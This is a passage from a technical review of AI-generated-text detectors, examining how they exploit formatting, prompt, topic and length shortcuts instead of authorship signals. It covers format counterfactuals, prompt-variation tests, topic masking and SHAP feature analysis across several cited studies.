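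In a dataset of social media posts about disasters, Zhou and Zhan found a retweet marker with no user name after it in 10.8% of the machine posts and in none of the human ones. The generator had invented user names, and a cleaning script deleted the names but left the markers. Every post with this cue in this dataset is machine-generated, but a rule based on the cue alone would be only about 55% accurate, because almost 90% of machine posts don't have it. A placeholder for user names is more useful. It appears in 43% of human posts and 6% of machine posts, so a rule based on it would be 68% accurate.

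Probes suggest that other benchmarks also contain shortcuts. *SV-Detect* (2026) reports that a logistic regression on style patterns reaches an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on the MIRAGE benchmark and 0.88 to 0.91 on DetectRL. But its features include words such as "moreover" and "showcase", so it doesn't measure formatting alone. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) finds exploitable differences in length and punctuation in existing Korean benchmarks, so the problem is not confined to English.

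### Why the tokenizer matters

A detector can use a spacing cue only if its tokenizer, the program that splits a text into tokens, preserves the spacing. RoBERTa's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which preserves line breaks and repeated spaces. DeBERTa-v3, the version that Voznyuk and Grabovoy used, has a SentencePiece tokenizer, which discards them. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* documentation page describes whitespace cleaning as part of SentencePiece's original preprocessing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy confirmed that DeBERTa receives the same tokens from an abstract before and after normalizing, so it cannot learn to count line breaks, however strongly they predict the label.

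They fine-tuned both encoders on each arXiv subset and tested them on more abstracts from the same subset:

| Subset | Surface probe | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 arXiv | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval-2024 arXiv | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING 2025 arXiv | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

Voznyuk and Grabovoy conclude that scores on these benchmarks are not comparable between encoders with different tokenizers, so RoBERTa's lead in the last two columns does not show that it is much better at recognising machine text. DeBERTa's scores are close to those of the surface probe after normalizing (0.73 to 0.75), which fits their explanation.

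DeBERTa's lack of access to whitespace can't fully explain its score of 0.711 on the SemEval abstracts, though. The classifier that uses only words has no access to whitespace either, and it scored 0.880. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned another encoder with a SentencePiece tokenizer, XLM-R, and it labelled all of the arXiv abstracts in their test correctly. Their task was easier because ChatGPT had written all the machine texts, whereas M4 as a whole has several generators. Still, DeBERTa could probably have done better from the words alone. Voznyuk and Grabovoy tried only one size of the model, trained it for three passes over the data, and concede that a larger or better-tuned one might score higher.

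RoBERTa allows a cleaner comparison because one can keep the model and change only the text. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy normalized the arXiv abstracts before training, RoBERTa's score on abstracts from the same source fell by 0.225 on average. When they trained it on the raw abstracts and tested it on benchmarks without the cue, it gave every text the same label.

RoBERTa's results also weaken one of the paper's main claims, that the surface probe beat every detector on the arXiv subsets. The probe beat DeBERTa, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, whose best score was 0.868, but RoBERTa matched it on two subsets and scored well above it on the third.

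### Testing the detector: format counterfactuals

A probe can't show that a detector already in use depends on formatting. An early hint of such dependence came from *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (2024), which applied SHAP to a RoBERTa detector trained on arXiv text. SHAP estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output, and it ranked punctuation marks and whitespace among the most important features. Feature importance doesn't measure how many verdicts would change without the feature, so one has to change the formatting and run the detector again to find out.

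Voznyuk and Grabovoy call the altered text a format counterfactual. They make it as follows:

1. Measure the formatting of the human texts in a subset: how long the lines are, how often a double space follows a sentence, and how often curly quotation marks and long dashes appear. These measurements form the human profile. Do the same for the machine texts to get the machine profile.
2. Take a machine text and normalize it.
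3. Make one copy with the human profile and one with the machine profile.
4. Check by program that both copies contain the same letters and digits as the original, in the same order.
5. Run the detector on the original and on both copies.

If the detector relies only on the words, it should give all three versions the same verdict. But some detectors are unstable, and almost any edit will change some of their verdicts. The copy with the machine profile serves as a placebo because it undergoes the same kind of editing but doesn't end up looking more like the human texts. It therefore shows how many verdicts change because of instability alone.

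Let *T* be the machine texts that the detector originally labels correctly, and |*T*| their number. Write *x*_H for the copy of text *x* with the human profile and *x*_M for the copy with the machine profile. *D* is the detector's verdict, and **1**[...] equals 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The Artifact Reliance Score, or ARS, is the share of correct verdicts that the human profile reverses:

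ARS = (1/|*T*|) Σ **1**[*D*(*x*_H) = human], summed over all *x* in *T*

The placebo score is the same with the machine profile:

ARS_placebo = (1/|*T*|) Σ **1**[*D*(*x*_M) = human]

The corrected score is the difference:

ARS_net = ARS − ARS_placebo

Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested the detector released with HC3, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, on 500 machine texts from the M4 arXiv abstracts. It labelled 183 of them as machine text. Its net score was 0.579, so the human profile made it mislabel about 106 (0.579 × 183) more of those 183 texts than the placebo did, without changing any of their words.

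This score has a weakness, which Voznyuk and Grabovoy point out themselves. A detector that catches only 183 of 500 machine texts may be catching those whose formatting looks most machine-like. The human profile changes these texts the most, so the result may exaggerate how much the detector depends on formatting in general. They therefore prefer a second measure, which uses all the machine texts and the detector's score *s*, between 0 and 1, instead of its verdict. They compute the average drop in the score under the human profile and subtract the average drop under the placebo. The score of the original text cancels out, which leaves

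Δ_net = (1/*N*) Σ [*s*(*x*_M) − *s*(*x*_H)]

where the sum runs over all *N* machine texts. For the HC3 detector on the M4 abstracts, Δ_net is 0.267.

The paper's abstract appears to confuse the two measures. It states that re-wrapping a machine-written abstract reverses 20–27% of a detector's correct decisions, but in the body of the paper, 0.20 to 0.27 is the average drop in score on the three arXiv subsets, and the share of reversed decisions is 42–58%. "Re-wrapping" is also a simplification, since the human profile brings in double spaces, quotation marks and dashes as well as line breaks.

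### What the three detectors did

Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested two more public detectors, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector and RADAR. RADAR's developers trained it against a program that paraphrased machine text to escape detection. None of the three detectors had been trained on the ten subsets. Each cell below gives ARS_net, then Δ_net.

| Subset | HC3 detector | GPT-2 detector | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
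| SemEval-2024 arXiv | 0.453 / 0.200 | 0.343 / 0.137 | 0.177 / −0.006 |
| M4 arXiv | 0.579 / 0.267 | 0.230 / 0.121 | 0.054 / −0.019 |
| COLING 2025 arXiv | 0.423 / 0.207 | 0.347 / 0.138 | 0.115 / 0.013 |
| M4 reviews | 0.312 / 0.097 | 0.003 / 0.002 | 0.000 / −0.002 |
| IDMGSP introductions | −0.339 / −0.171 | −0.005 / −0.005 | 0.035 / 0.046 |
| CHEAT | −0.016 / −0.010 | 0.004 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.001 |

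The HC3 detector depends on formatting the most. Normalizing the M4 reviews made it lose almost a third of its correct verdicts but barely affected the surface probe. The GPT-2 detector depends on formatting less, and only in the arXiv subsets.

It is safer to say that RADAR shows no consistent dependence on formatting than to conclude, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy do, that it does not rely on formatting at all, which goes slightly too far. Its average score on the arXiv subsets hardly changes, but an average change near zero can hide rises and falls that cancel out. On the SemEval abstracts, the human profile reverses a net 18% of RADAR's correct verdicts. That is only about 20 texts, because RADAR had caught 113 of the 500, and some of them may have been close to the threshold.

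The negative scores for IDMGSP are the best evidence that the method measures what it should. In this subset the cue is reversed, with line breaks in 24% of the machine introductions and none of the human ones. If the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a sign of human writing, the machine profile should reverse more of its correct verdicts than the human profile. The machine profile reversed 41.8% of them and the human profile 7.9%, so the net score is 0.079 − 0.418 = −0.339. Any exaggeration caused by the choice of texts would only raise the score, so it can't explain a negative one. On CHEAT, where the two classes have nearly the same formatting, the effect is indistinguishable from zero, as expected.

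This control supports the claim about the HC3 detector, but not the one about the GPT-2 detector, whose result on IDMGSP is close to zero instead of clearly negative. IDMGSP includes text generated by GPT-2, and the detector correctly flagged 86% of the machine-generated introductions. Perhaps its scores were too extreme for line breaks to make much difference.

The HC3 detector may be so sensitive to spacing because of its training data, though nobody has traced the cause. The human answers in HC3 have stray spaces before punctuation, and RoBERTa's tokenizer uses a separate token for a full stop that follows a space. A network trained on these texts could easily learn to treat such spacing as a sign of human writing.

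In these tests, adding line breaks made machine text look human to the detectors, but removing them from human text rarely caused the opposite error. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy applied the machine profile to human texts that a detector had labelled correctly, at most 2% of the verdicts changed. That is somewhat reassuring for a student who fears a false accusation, but a trivial edit can still defeat a detector that a journal uses to catch generated abstracts.

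### How far the results reach

The surface probe is much easier to run than the counterfactuals, so it would be useful if its score predicted their results. Voznyuk and Grabovoy ranked the ten subsets by the probe's score and by the HC3 detector's net ARS. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the formatting-only AUC, the correlation was 0.77. The word-frequency classifier showed no such agreement, so shortcut use tracks how easily surface features separate the classes rather than how easy detection is in general.

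Ten subsets is a very small sample, and six of them are derived from M4, so they aren't really independent. The probe results also failed to predict how much worse a detector trained on one subset would do on the others (the rank correlation was −0.16), so a clean probe result doesn't guarantee that a detector will generalise.

The detectors are the bigger limitation. All three are older public models, and they caught only between 23% and 51% of the machine-generated arXiv abstracts with the original formatting. Their dependence on line breaks is therefore little evidence that a good detector depends on them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy advise against using ARS to rank detectors of very different accuracy. They didn't run the counterfactuals on any training-free detector, and every text was English scientific prose.

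Li and colleagues tested a newer detector with a wider range of formats. They paired 400 human-written arXiv passages with machine rewrites of the same content and laid out every passage in eight formats, including headings, bold type, lists, tables and chat layouts. For each detector, they divided the typical change in score when the machine rewrite replaces the human original by the typical change when the same text appears in another format. A useful detector's score should depend far more on the author than on the layout, so this ratio should be well above 1. It was 2.5 for the HC3 detector and 1.8 for OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, but only 0.9 for ModernBERT-Detect, a much stronger recent model, which means that changing the layout typically moved its score more than changing the author did.

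This ratio doesn't measure a detector's overall quality. ModernBERT-Detect separated human and machine passages considerably better than the other two, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.64. But its dependence on layout can make it wrongly flag people's writing. Li and colleagues set its threshold so that it should wrongly flag 1% of human passages. It flagged 7.7% in the worst of the eight formats and 0.8% after they normalized the formatting. For the HC3 detector, the rate fell from 4.3% to 0.8%. So Voznyuk and Grabovoy's finding that formatting rarely makes detectors mistake human text for machine text applies to line breaks and a few punctuation marks, but not to headings, tables and lists, which both readers and detectors may associate with chatbots.

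### Testing the whole pipeline

The text a person sees and the input a detector receives can differ, so a format test has to check both. For example, two visibly different layouts give DeBERTa identical tokens. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes the reverse in a Russian detection system that sorts each document into headings and prose before classifying it. Removing the bold markers from one document left its 14,485 characters of extracted text unchanged, but the system had been using the markers to recognise headings. Without them, it treated some headings as prose, so the prose section grew from 5,540 to 5,792 characters, and the count of bold fragments fell from 76 to 0. The classifier therefore received different input, which a comparison of the extracted text alone would have missed.

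A detector can also do fairly well on these tests. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built a detector for computer code, where layout is a likely shortcut because people indent and space their code differently. A probe given only whitespace reached an average AUROC of 0.60, not much better than guessing. Removing all formatting differences lowered the detector's AUROC by 3.5 points, and on files written entirely by a model it stayed 25 to 30 points above the whitespace probe's, so most of the detector's performance comes from something other than layout.

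Even so, a 3.5-point drop may matter more than it seems. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues removed the comments from the code, which also lowered the detector's score by 3.5 points, and the share of machine-written files it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 47% to 21%. A format test should therefore also report how much the detection rate falls at the strict threshold a university or company would use.

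Cues in the words themselves are much harder to test than formatting cues. A format counterfactual works because a program can change the spacing and confirm that the words are the same. But nobody can change average word length, the main surface difference in GPABench2 and CHEAT, without changing the words. A paraphrase might alter the meaning, tone and vocabulary all at once, so if the verdict changed, it would be hard to tell why. The word-based classifier's near-perfect scores on these two collections are therefore hard to interpret, especially since ChatGPT wrote every machine abstract in both, using just four prompt templates in GPABench2.

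## Do detectors learn the prompt or the topic instead of the author?

A dataset's wording can contain shortcuts that cleaning up spaces and punctuation doesn't remove. The wording depends on the prompts used to generate the machine texts and on the subjects each class covers.

### One prompt per task

In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) represent a machine-generated text as G(*t*, *a*, *x*), where G is the generator, *t* is the wording of the task, *a* is any added instruction, such as a request for a friendly tone, and *x* is the content, such as the question to be answered. Dataset builders usually fix *t* and *a* for each task and vary only *x*. In the essay collection ArguGPT, for example, every prompt asks whether the writer agrees with a statement and requests specific reasons and examples.

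Because *x* changes from text to text, memorising content doesn't help a detector much. The machine texts share the generator's own habits and whatever *t* and *a* add to them. The detector can't separate the two because its training data includes no text generated under other instructions. If the prompt asks for reasons and examples, an essay full of "for example" will look machine-written to the detector. As with other shortcuts, a held-out test won't reveal this error.

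Park and colleagues tested this on the HC3 detector, using two 2023 versions of ChatGPT. The machine texts were answers to questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and passages matched to news articles (XSum) and Wikipedia paragraphs (SQuAD). Changing the instructions to ChatGPT sharply lowered the detector's AUROC, in the worst case from 0.92 to 0.45. Park and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned to rely on the style of its training prompts.

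They also ran two training-free detectors on the same texts, which lets us check that inference. One uses perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts the text well, and the other is DetectGPT. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after the change of instructions.

| ChatGPT version and texts | HC3 detector | Perplexity | DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, ELI5 | 0.93 → 0.78 | 0.98 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.87 |
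| March, news | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.93 → 0.88 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| March, Wikipedia | 0.96 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.94 → 0.92 |
| June, ELI5 | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.97 → 0.56 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| June, news | 0.86 → 0.64 | 0.87 → 0.71 | 0.79 → 0.74 |
| June, Wikipedia | 0.92 → 0.45 | 0.97 → 0.70 | 0.93 → 0.87 |

The perplexity detector was never trained on HC3's prompts, so it can't have learned their style. Yet its performance also fell sharply with the June version, and on ELI5 it fell even more than the HC3 detector's. The new instructions must have changed the text in ways that would hurt even a detector with no learned shortcuts, so shortcuts can't explain all of the HC3 detector's drop.

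The March results support the diagnosis better. The trained HC3 detector lost between 0.08 and 0.16, and the perplexity detector between 0.01 and 0.09. On each set of texts, the HC3 detector lost roughly 0.07 to 0.1 more than the perplexity detector. In June, that difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.21. The difference is only a crude estimate of the loss specific to the trained detector, because the two detectors start from different scores and may not respond equally to the same change in a text. Retraining the HC3 detector on more varied prompts improved it a great deal, which also fits the diagnosis.

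### Ordinary requests

Even people who aren't trying to fool a detector rarely use the same prompt as a dataset's builder. In *How You Prompt Matters!*, Koike, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023) added one of eleven requirements to a plain request for an essay. The requirements were based on how teachers grade, such as correct grammar, logical organisation or a clear position. For each requirement, they mixed 500 machine essays with 500 human ones and computed each detector's F1 score for the machine class. For comparison, they ran the plain prompt twelve times and tried twelve rewordings of it.

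The table shows the standard deviation of the F1 score in each case, in percentage points. The ArguGPT detector is a RoBERTa model trained on the ArguGPT essay collection. The third detector is ChatGPT, with five human and five machine essays in its prompt as examples.

| Detector | Generator | Same prompt repeated | Prompt reworded | Requirement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | ChatGPT | 1.0 | 4.1 | 12.8 |
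| HC3 | GPT-4 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| ArguGPT | ChatGPT | 0.3 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| ArguGPT | GPT-4 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 14.4 |
| ChatGPT with examples | ChatGPT | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT with examples | GPT-4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Rewording a request changes the detector's score little, but requesting something different can change it a lot. The largest single drop was 40.3 points. The averages make this effect look more general than it is. In the two worst cases, 12.8 and 14.4, about four-fifths of the variance comes from two of the eleven requirements, both about word choice. Most of the others moved the score by less than ten points.

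Koike and colleagues repeated the experiment with Davinci-002, an older model that follows instructions poorly. It met the added requirements 49% of the time, compared with 87% for ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the requirements then had almost no effect on any detector's results. Koike and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models get better at following instructions.

They suggest that the two trained detectors are fragile because their training data came from too few kinds of instruction. That is plausible, but they did not also test a training-free detector, as Park and colleagues did with perplexity. They therefore can't rule out that essays with more unusual vocabulary may be harder for any detector to recognise as machine text. ChatGPT's steady results when given examples are also hard to interpret, because its ten examples came from the same essay collection as the test.

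### Newer tests of the prompt

These experiments used the chatbots of 2023. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) ran a larger and cleaner test with seven open models from 2024 and early 2025, including Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. They took 3,000 human texts from each of four sources (scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions) and had every model write a counterpart to each text under six kinds of prompt. One was a bare request, while others supplied human examples, asked the model to work step by step, or had it criticise and revise its own draft. Most prompts specified the length of the human original, and the researchers removed headings, lists and stock openings such as "Certainly!".

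Xia and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate detector on each combination of prompt, model and source. Each detector was nearly perfect on new text from its own combination, and most lost little accuracy when only the prompt changed. But average accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when either the training texts or the test texts came from the prompt containing three human examples. Presumably the generator picks up some of the examples' style, which is a mild form of imitating a particular author.

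These results are more encouraging than those from 2023, but they don't contradict them. None of the six prompts demanded unusual vocabulary, which hurt detection most in the essay experiment. Averages over seven models and four sources can also hide bad cases. For reviews by Llama 3.3, detectors trained on one of the step-by-step prompts did much worse on some of the others, and accuracy closely followed the change in the number of short sentences (a correlation above 0.7). Across all models and sources, no feature had a cross-prompt correlation much above 0.1, so prompt shortcuts seem to be numerous and specific to particular cases rather than universal. Xia and colleagues note that these correlations don't prove the detectors used the features in question.

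El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, compared the effect of the prompt with that of the generator. Their detector is a linear classifier over 284 features, such as verb forms, emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. They trained it on comments from ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, and tested it on comments from the same forum in MAGE, a dataset with different prompts. Macro-F1 was about 0.99 within the first dataset. Across datasets, it was 0.87 when both contained only OpenAI and Llama models, and 0.85 with the training and test datasets swapped. When both datasets included all their available generators, these scores fell to 0.77 and 0.45. Changing the prompts therefore lowered macro-F1 by at most 12 to 14 points, some of which may come from other differences between the datasets, while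 mismatched generators could lower it far more.

### How a topic becomes a cue

A trained detector can learn a subject as a shortcut when that subject is more common in one class than in the other, as when the human reviews are about hotels and the machine reviews are about cars. Subject matter can also mislead a training-free detector, though this is less obvious because there is no training set that could be unbalanced.

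Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assaying the Robustness of Zero-Shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, showed that it can. They had GPT-2 continue the openings of Python programs, news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and short stories, and used the same model to score the results. They first measured the average entropy (the spread of the model's predictions) for each kind of text. It was lowest for code (2.0) and highest for stories (3.2). The AUROC of the log-likelihood detector rose in the same order:

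| | Code | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.01 | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.19 |
| AUROC | 0.710 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.965 |

The explanation makes sense, though four kinds of text are too few to establish a general rule. Programmers often have little choice about the next symbol, so human and machine code look much alike. Storytellers have far more choice, so they have more opportunity to write something the model would not predict.

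Zhang and colleagues then mismatched the classes. They kept the human texts fixed and changed the kind of machine text the detector had to pick out:

| Machine texts | AUROC against human stories | AUROC against human code |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.965 | 0.348 |
| Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.444 |
| News | 0.992 | 0.521 |
| Code | 0.983 | 0.710 |

The detector looks nearly perfect at separating machine code from human stories, but it is mostly telling code from stories. It is mediocre when both classes are code. The same bias hurts it on machine stories against human code, because human code is more predictable and so tends to get the higher score. DetectGPT scored 0.344 on that pairing, even though it compares each passage with rewrites of itself, which might be expected to help.

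Balancing the classes doesn't fully solve this. When both classes contained stories and code, the log-likelihood detector's AUROC was 0.751, compared with 0.965 on stories alone. A single threshold for a varied collection will be too strict for some subjects and too lenient for others. For example, a threshold set on human stories is likely to produce many false positives on human code.

The kind of text still matters with generators much newer than GPT-2. El Attar and colleagues trained their classifier on MAGE and then tested it on text from GPT-5.6-sol. In every case, the model was prompted to continue the first 30 words of a human text. AUROC was 1.000 on CNN news, 0.874 on both film reviews and medical abstracts, and 0.758 on summaries of dialogues. This is a trained detector, so the test doesn't directly repeat the 2023 experiment.

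### Topic, or something that comes with it?

Detectors often do badly on a new dataset, but the change of topic isn't necessarily the reason. In Xia and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell most when the source of the text changed. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts were as little as 57% accurate on news by the same model, where guessing gives 50%. But news differs from abstracts in much more than subject; abstracts contain more passive verbs, for example. No single linguistic feature explained the drop in accuracy once Xia and colleagues corrected for having tested 80 of them.

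Detectors may be learning text length in part. When El Attar and colleagues left one kind of text out of the training data, macro-F1 on that kind averaged 10 points lower than for a classifier trained on it. The three largest drops, of 20 to 23 points, were on very short stories, everyday scenarios and brief technology news, which differ from the other sources mainly in length.

In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a DeBERTa detector trained on HC3 scored between 0.499 and 0.607 AUROC on answers to ELI5 questions, close to guessing, whichever of five newer models had written the machine answers. The subjects were unlikely to be new to the detector, since Park and colleagues report that about 80% of HC3 itself comes from ELI5. A difference in how the two collections were processed, such as HC3's stray spaces before punctuation marks, therefore seems a more likely cause of the low scores than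 the change of domain proposed in the paper.

### Testing for a topic cue

The simplest precaution is to pair human and machine texts on the same topic. To check the match, one can train a classifier on content words alone and see whether it separates human from machine texts. A high score suggests a topic cue but doesn't prove one, because generators may also use certain content words more often than people do when writing on the same topic.

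Researchers who identify human authors have dealt with this problem for much longer, since each person tends to write about the same topics. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023) surveys their work and describes a benchmark meant to test identification across different topics, on which a model using only content words still reached an AUC of 0.95. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can name the person who wrote a text, and includes a topic-only baseline to check for the same problem.

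A second test is to mask the content words. Halvani and Graner (2020), in *POSNoise*, do it as follows:

1. Label every word with its part of speech.
2. Keep punctuation and everything on a fixed list of words and phrases that carry little content, such as "because", "might" and "in contrast".
3. Replace each remaining noun, verb, adjective, adverb or name with a symbol for its category.

POSNoise removes a text's topic but keeps its sentence structure. It turns "Regarding the lexicon, the model allows for clusters" into "Regarding the #, the # Ø for #", where # stands for a noun and Ø for a verb. Halvani and Graner compared it with an older technique that keeps only the most common English words and replaces the rest with asterisks. They tested six methods for deciding whether two texts share an author on seven collections, and POSNoise gave higher accuracy in 34 of the 42 combinations.

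Masking doesn't remove the topic completely. Halvani and Graner trained a classifier to sort BBC news into its five subject categories using only function words such as "the" and "because", and it was right 70% of the time. A detector that still does well on masked text could therefore be using some topic information.

A drop in performance after masking is also ambiguous. Wang points out that masking removes evidence about the author as well as the topic, and that identification methods usually score lower on POSNoise text than on the original. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) therefore masks in stages, from nouns alone to every word that might convey content, to show where performance starts to fall.

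The ambiguity is probably worse for machine text, because much of the difference between people and language models is in their choice of verbs and adjectives. *Detecting Subtle Differences between Human and Model Languages* (2024) measures how predictability rises and falls through a text. Neutralising the nouns, verbs and adjectives changed this pattern much more in GPT-4's text than in human text, which suggests that those words provide some of the evidence a detector needs.

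Matching topics before masking therefore makes sense. Any performance a detector then loses under masking must have depended mainly on word choice. Some of that word choice will reflect the generator's own vocabulary, and some will reflect the prompt. Separating the two requires changing the prompt while keeping the generator and topics fixed.

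## What happens when detectors meet new kinds of text and new language models?

Detectors usually do worse on text from new sources, sometimes much worse. The organisers of the COLING 2025 contest fine-tuned a RoBERTa detector on about 610,000 texts from three public collections as a baseline. Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*, report that its macro-F1 was 0.959 on held-out texts from the same collections. Its macro-F1 fell to 0.734 on the final test, which included new sources such as language-exam essays and further sets of peer reviews. The best of the 36 teams reached 0.831 on that test.

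A fall like this could happen because the detector relied on a shortcut and the new text lacks the cue it learned. But the new text could also be harder for any detector to classify. Or the detector may still give machine texts higher scores than human ones, but its threshold for calling a text machine-written is too high or too low for the new text. A single F1 score isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

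### Thirty features and two training sets

Pudasaini and colleagues blame shortcuts for detectors' failures on unfamiliar text. For each of two collections, PAN 2025 and COLING 2025, they chose the best 30 of their 38 features and trained four standard classifiers: logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine (SVM) and XGBoost. An SVM looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

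The PAN collection contains essays, news and fiction, and many of its human texts come from old novels or from people who were disguising their style. COLING's texts are more informational and shorter, with human texts averaging 260 words compared with 695 in PAN.

The table gives the F1 scores. The last row, calculated from the share of machine texts in each test set, is the score a program would get by labelling every text as machine-written.

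| Classifier | PAN → PAN | PAN → COLING | COLING → COLING | COLING → PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.973 | 0.766 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| XGBoost | 0.969 | 0.672 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| Random forest | 0.958 | 0.749 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 0.955 | 0.765 | 0.755 | 0.828 |
| Always "machine" | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

XGBoost's score fell the most, from 0.969 to 0.672. Pudasaini and colleagues take such drops as evidence that the classifiers learned features specific to the PAN collection rather than signs of machine authorship, though they acknowledge that COLING may be harder to classify.

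It is fairer to compare each classifier with the same kind trained on COLING. The SVM scores almost the same on COLING whether it was trained on PAN (0.766) or on COLING (0.768), and logistic regression does slightly better after training on PAN. The difficulty of COLING could therefore explain the whole drop of about 20 points for these two. But XGBoost scores 11 points lower after training on PAN than after training on COLING, and the random forest scores 5 points lower.

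A bigger problem is that all four PAN-trained classifiers score lower on COLING than a program that ignores the text (last row of the table), XGBoost by about 10 points and the others by about two or less. Three of the four COLING-trained classifiers score within about two points of the same program on PAN, which is weak support for Pudasaini and colleagues' suggestion that COLING's variety may produce classifiers that generalise better. The error counts showed that the COLING-trained random forest wrongly flagged 74% of human texts, despite an F1 of about 0.8.

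The COLING data may also be hard only for detectors that use these features. The sample in that error count is 37% human, which matches the contest's training and development data (about 38%) but not its final test (47%). If the sample comes from the development data, it contains the same kind of text on which the contest's RoBERTa detector scored 0.959. In that case, the seventh place that Pudasaini and colleagues report for the classifier is not a fair comparison either, because the contest ranked teams by macro-F1 on the final test. The random forest's macro-F1 on the easier sample is only about 0.6.

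### Newer language models

Pudasaini and colleagues also tested two of their classifiers on text from three language models released after both training collections were complete. The table shows the share of AI-generated texts that each classifier missed.

| Generator | Texts | SVM trained on PAN | Random forest trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
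| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The test contains no human texts, so a low miss rate on its own is weak evidence that a detector can tell human writing from machine writing. A classifier that labels three-quarters of human writing as machine-generated should also catch most machine writing.

The SVM missed about 177 of GPT-5.2's texts and only one of Gemini's, while the random forest did worst on Gemini. This is the best evidence in the paper that the two classifiers rely on different cues. If GPT-5.2 simply wrote more like a person than the other models, both classifiers should have done poorly on its texts. Different thresholds alone can't explain the results either, because if the two classifiers had ranked the texts identically, the one with the stricter threshold would have missed at least as many texts as the other from every generator. The evidence would be stronger if the classifiers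 were of the same type, and differences in subject or length between the three sets of texts could also have contributed to the results.

### Which features moved the verdicts

To find out what the classifiers were using, Pudasaini and colleagues turned to SHAP, which divides the credit for one prediction among the features. The method comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. One starts from the classifier's average output, reveals the text's features one at a time, and records how far the output moves at each step. Because a feature's effect can depend on which others are already known, SHAP averages over every possible order:

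φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature *i*, *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known.

Suppose a classifier with two features gives an average score of 0.60. For one text, knowing the paragraph count alone raises the score to 0.75, knowing the compression ratio alone raises it to 0.65, and knowing both raises it to 0.85. The paragraph count adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.175. The compression ratio adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.075. The two contributions add up to the full rise of 0.25.

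On PAN, the most influential feature was the diversity of parts of speech. On COLING, it was paragraph count, followed by the gzip ratio, which is a text's compressed size divided by its original size. In the individual COLING predictions that Pudasaini and colleagues examined, paragraph count contributed between 0.091 and 0.250. The errors of the random forest fit this:

| Texts | Number | Median paragraphs | Median words | Median gzip ratio |
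|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, labelled machine | 6,141 | 1 | 198 | 0.510 |
| Human, labelled human | 967 | 17 | 212 | 0.518 |
| Human, labelled machine | 2,753 | 1 | 171 | 0.548 |
| Machine, labelled human | 139 | 3 | 183 | 0.557 |

The classifier seems to treat a single paragraph as a sign of machine writing, and it flags people who write one.

The program counts a new paragraph at every line break, so some of these "paragraphs" may just be wrapped lines. The correctly recognised human texts have a median of 212 words and 17 paragraphs, or roughly 12 words per paragraph, which is about the length of an 80-character line. COLING contains human arXiv abstracts that still have their original line wrapping, so the most important feature on COLING could partly reflect the same collection artifact that Voznyuk and Grabovoy found. Dividing one median by another is only a rough check, though,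 and other texts with short lines would give a similar result.

The gzip ratio has a similar weakness. The machine texts that escaped detection have a high average ratio, 0.724, which Pudasaini and colleagues attribute to unusually varied language. Length is a simpler explanation, because gzip adds a fixed number of bytes to every file and so compresses very short texts badly. The most common length among the missed texts was 14 words. The median ratio of the missed texts is much closer to that of the other texts.

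Classifiers that detect machine authorship itself could still rely on different features in the two collections, although Pudasaini and colleagues argue that the same features would matter in both. Many of the features overlap (a longer text usually has more paragraphs and more grammatical patterns), so two classifiers can use different measures of much the same thing. A genuine sign of authorship can also rank low because one collection offers an easier cue. SHAP describes only the features a classifier used, and other features may also have worked.

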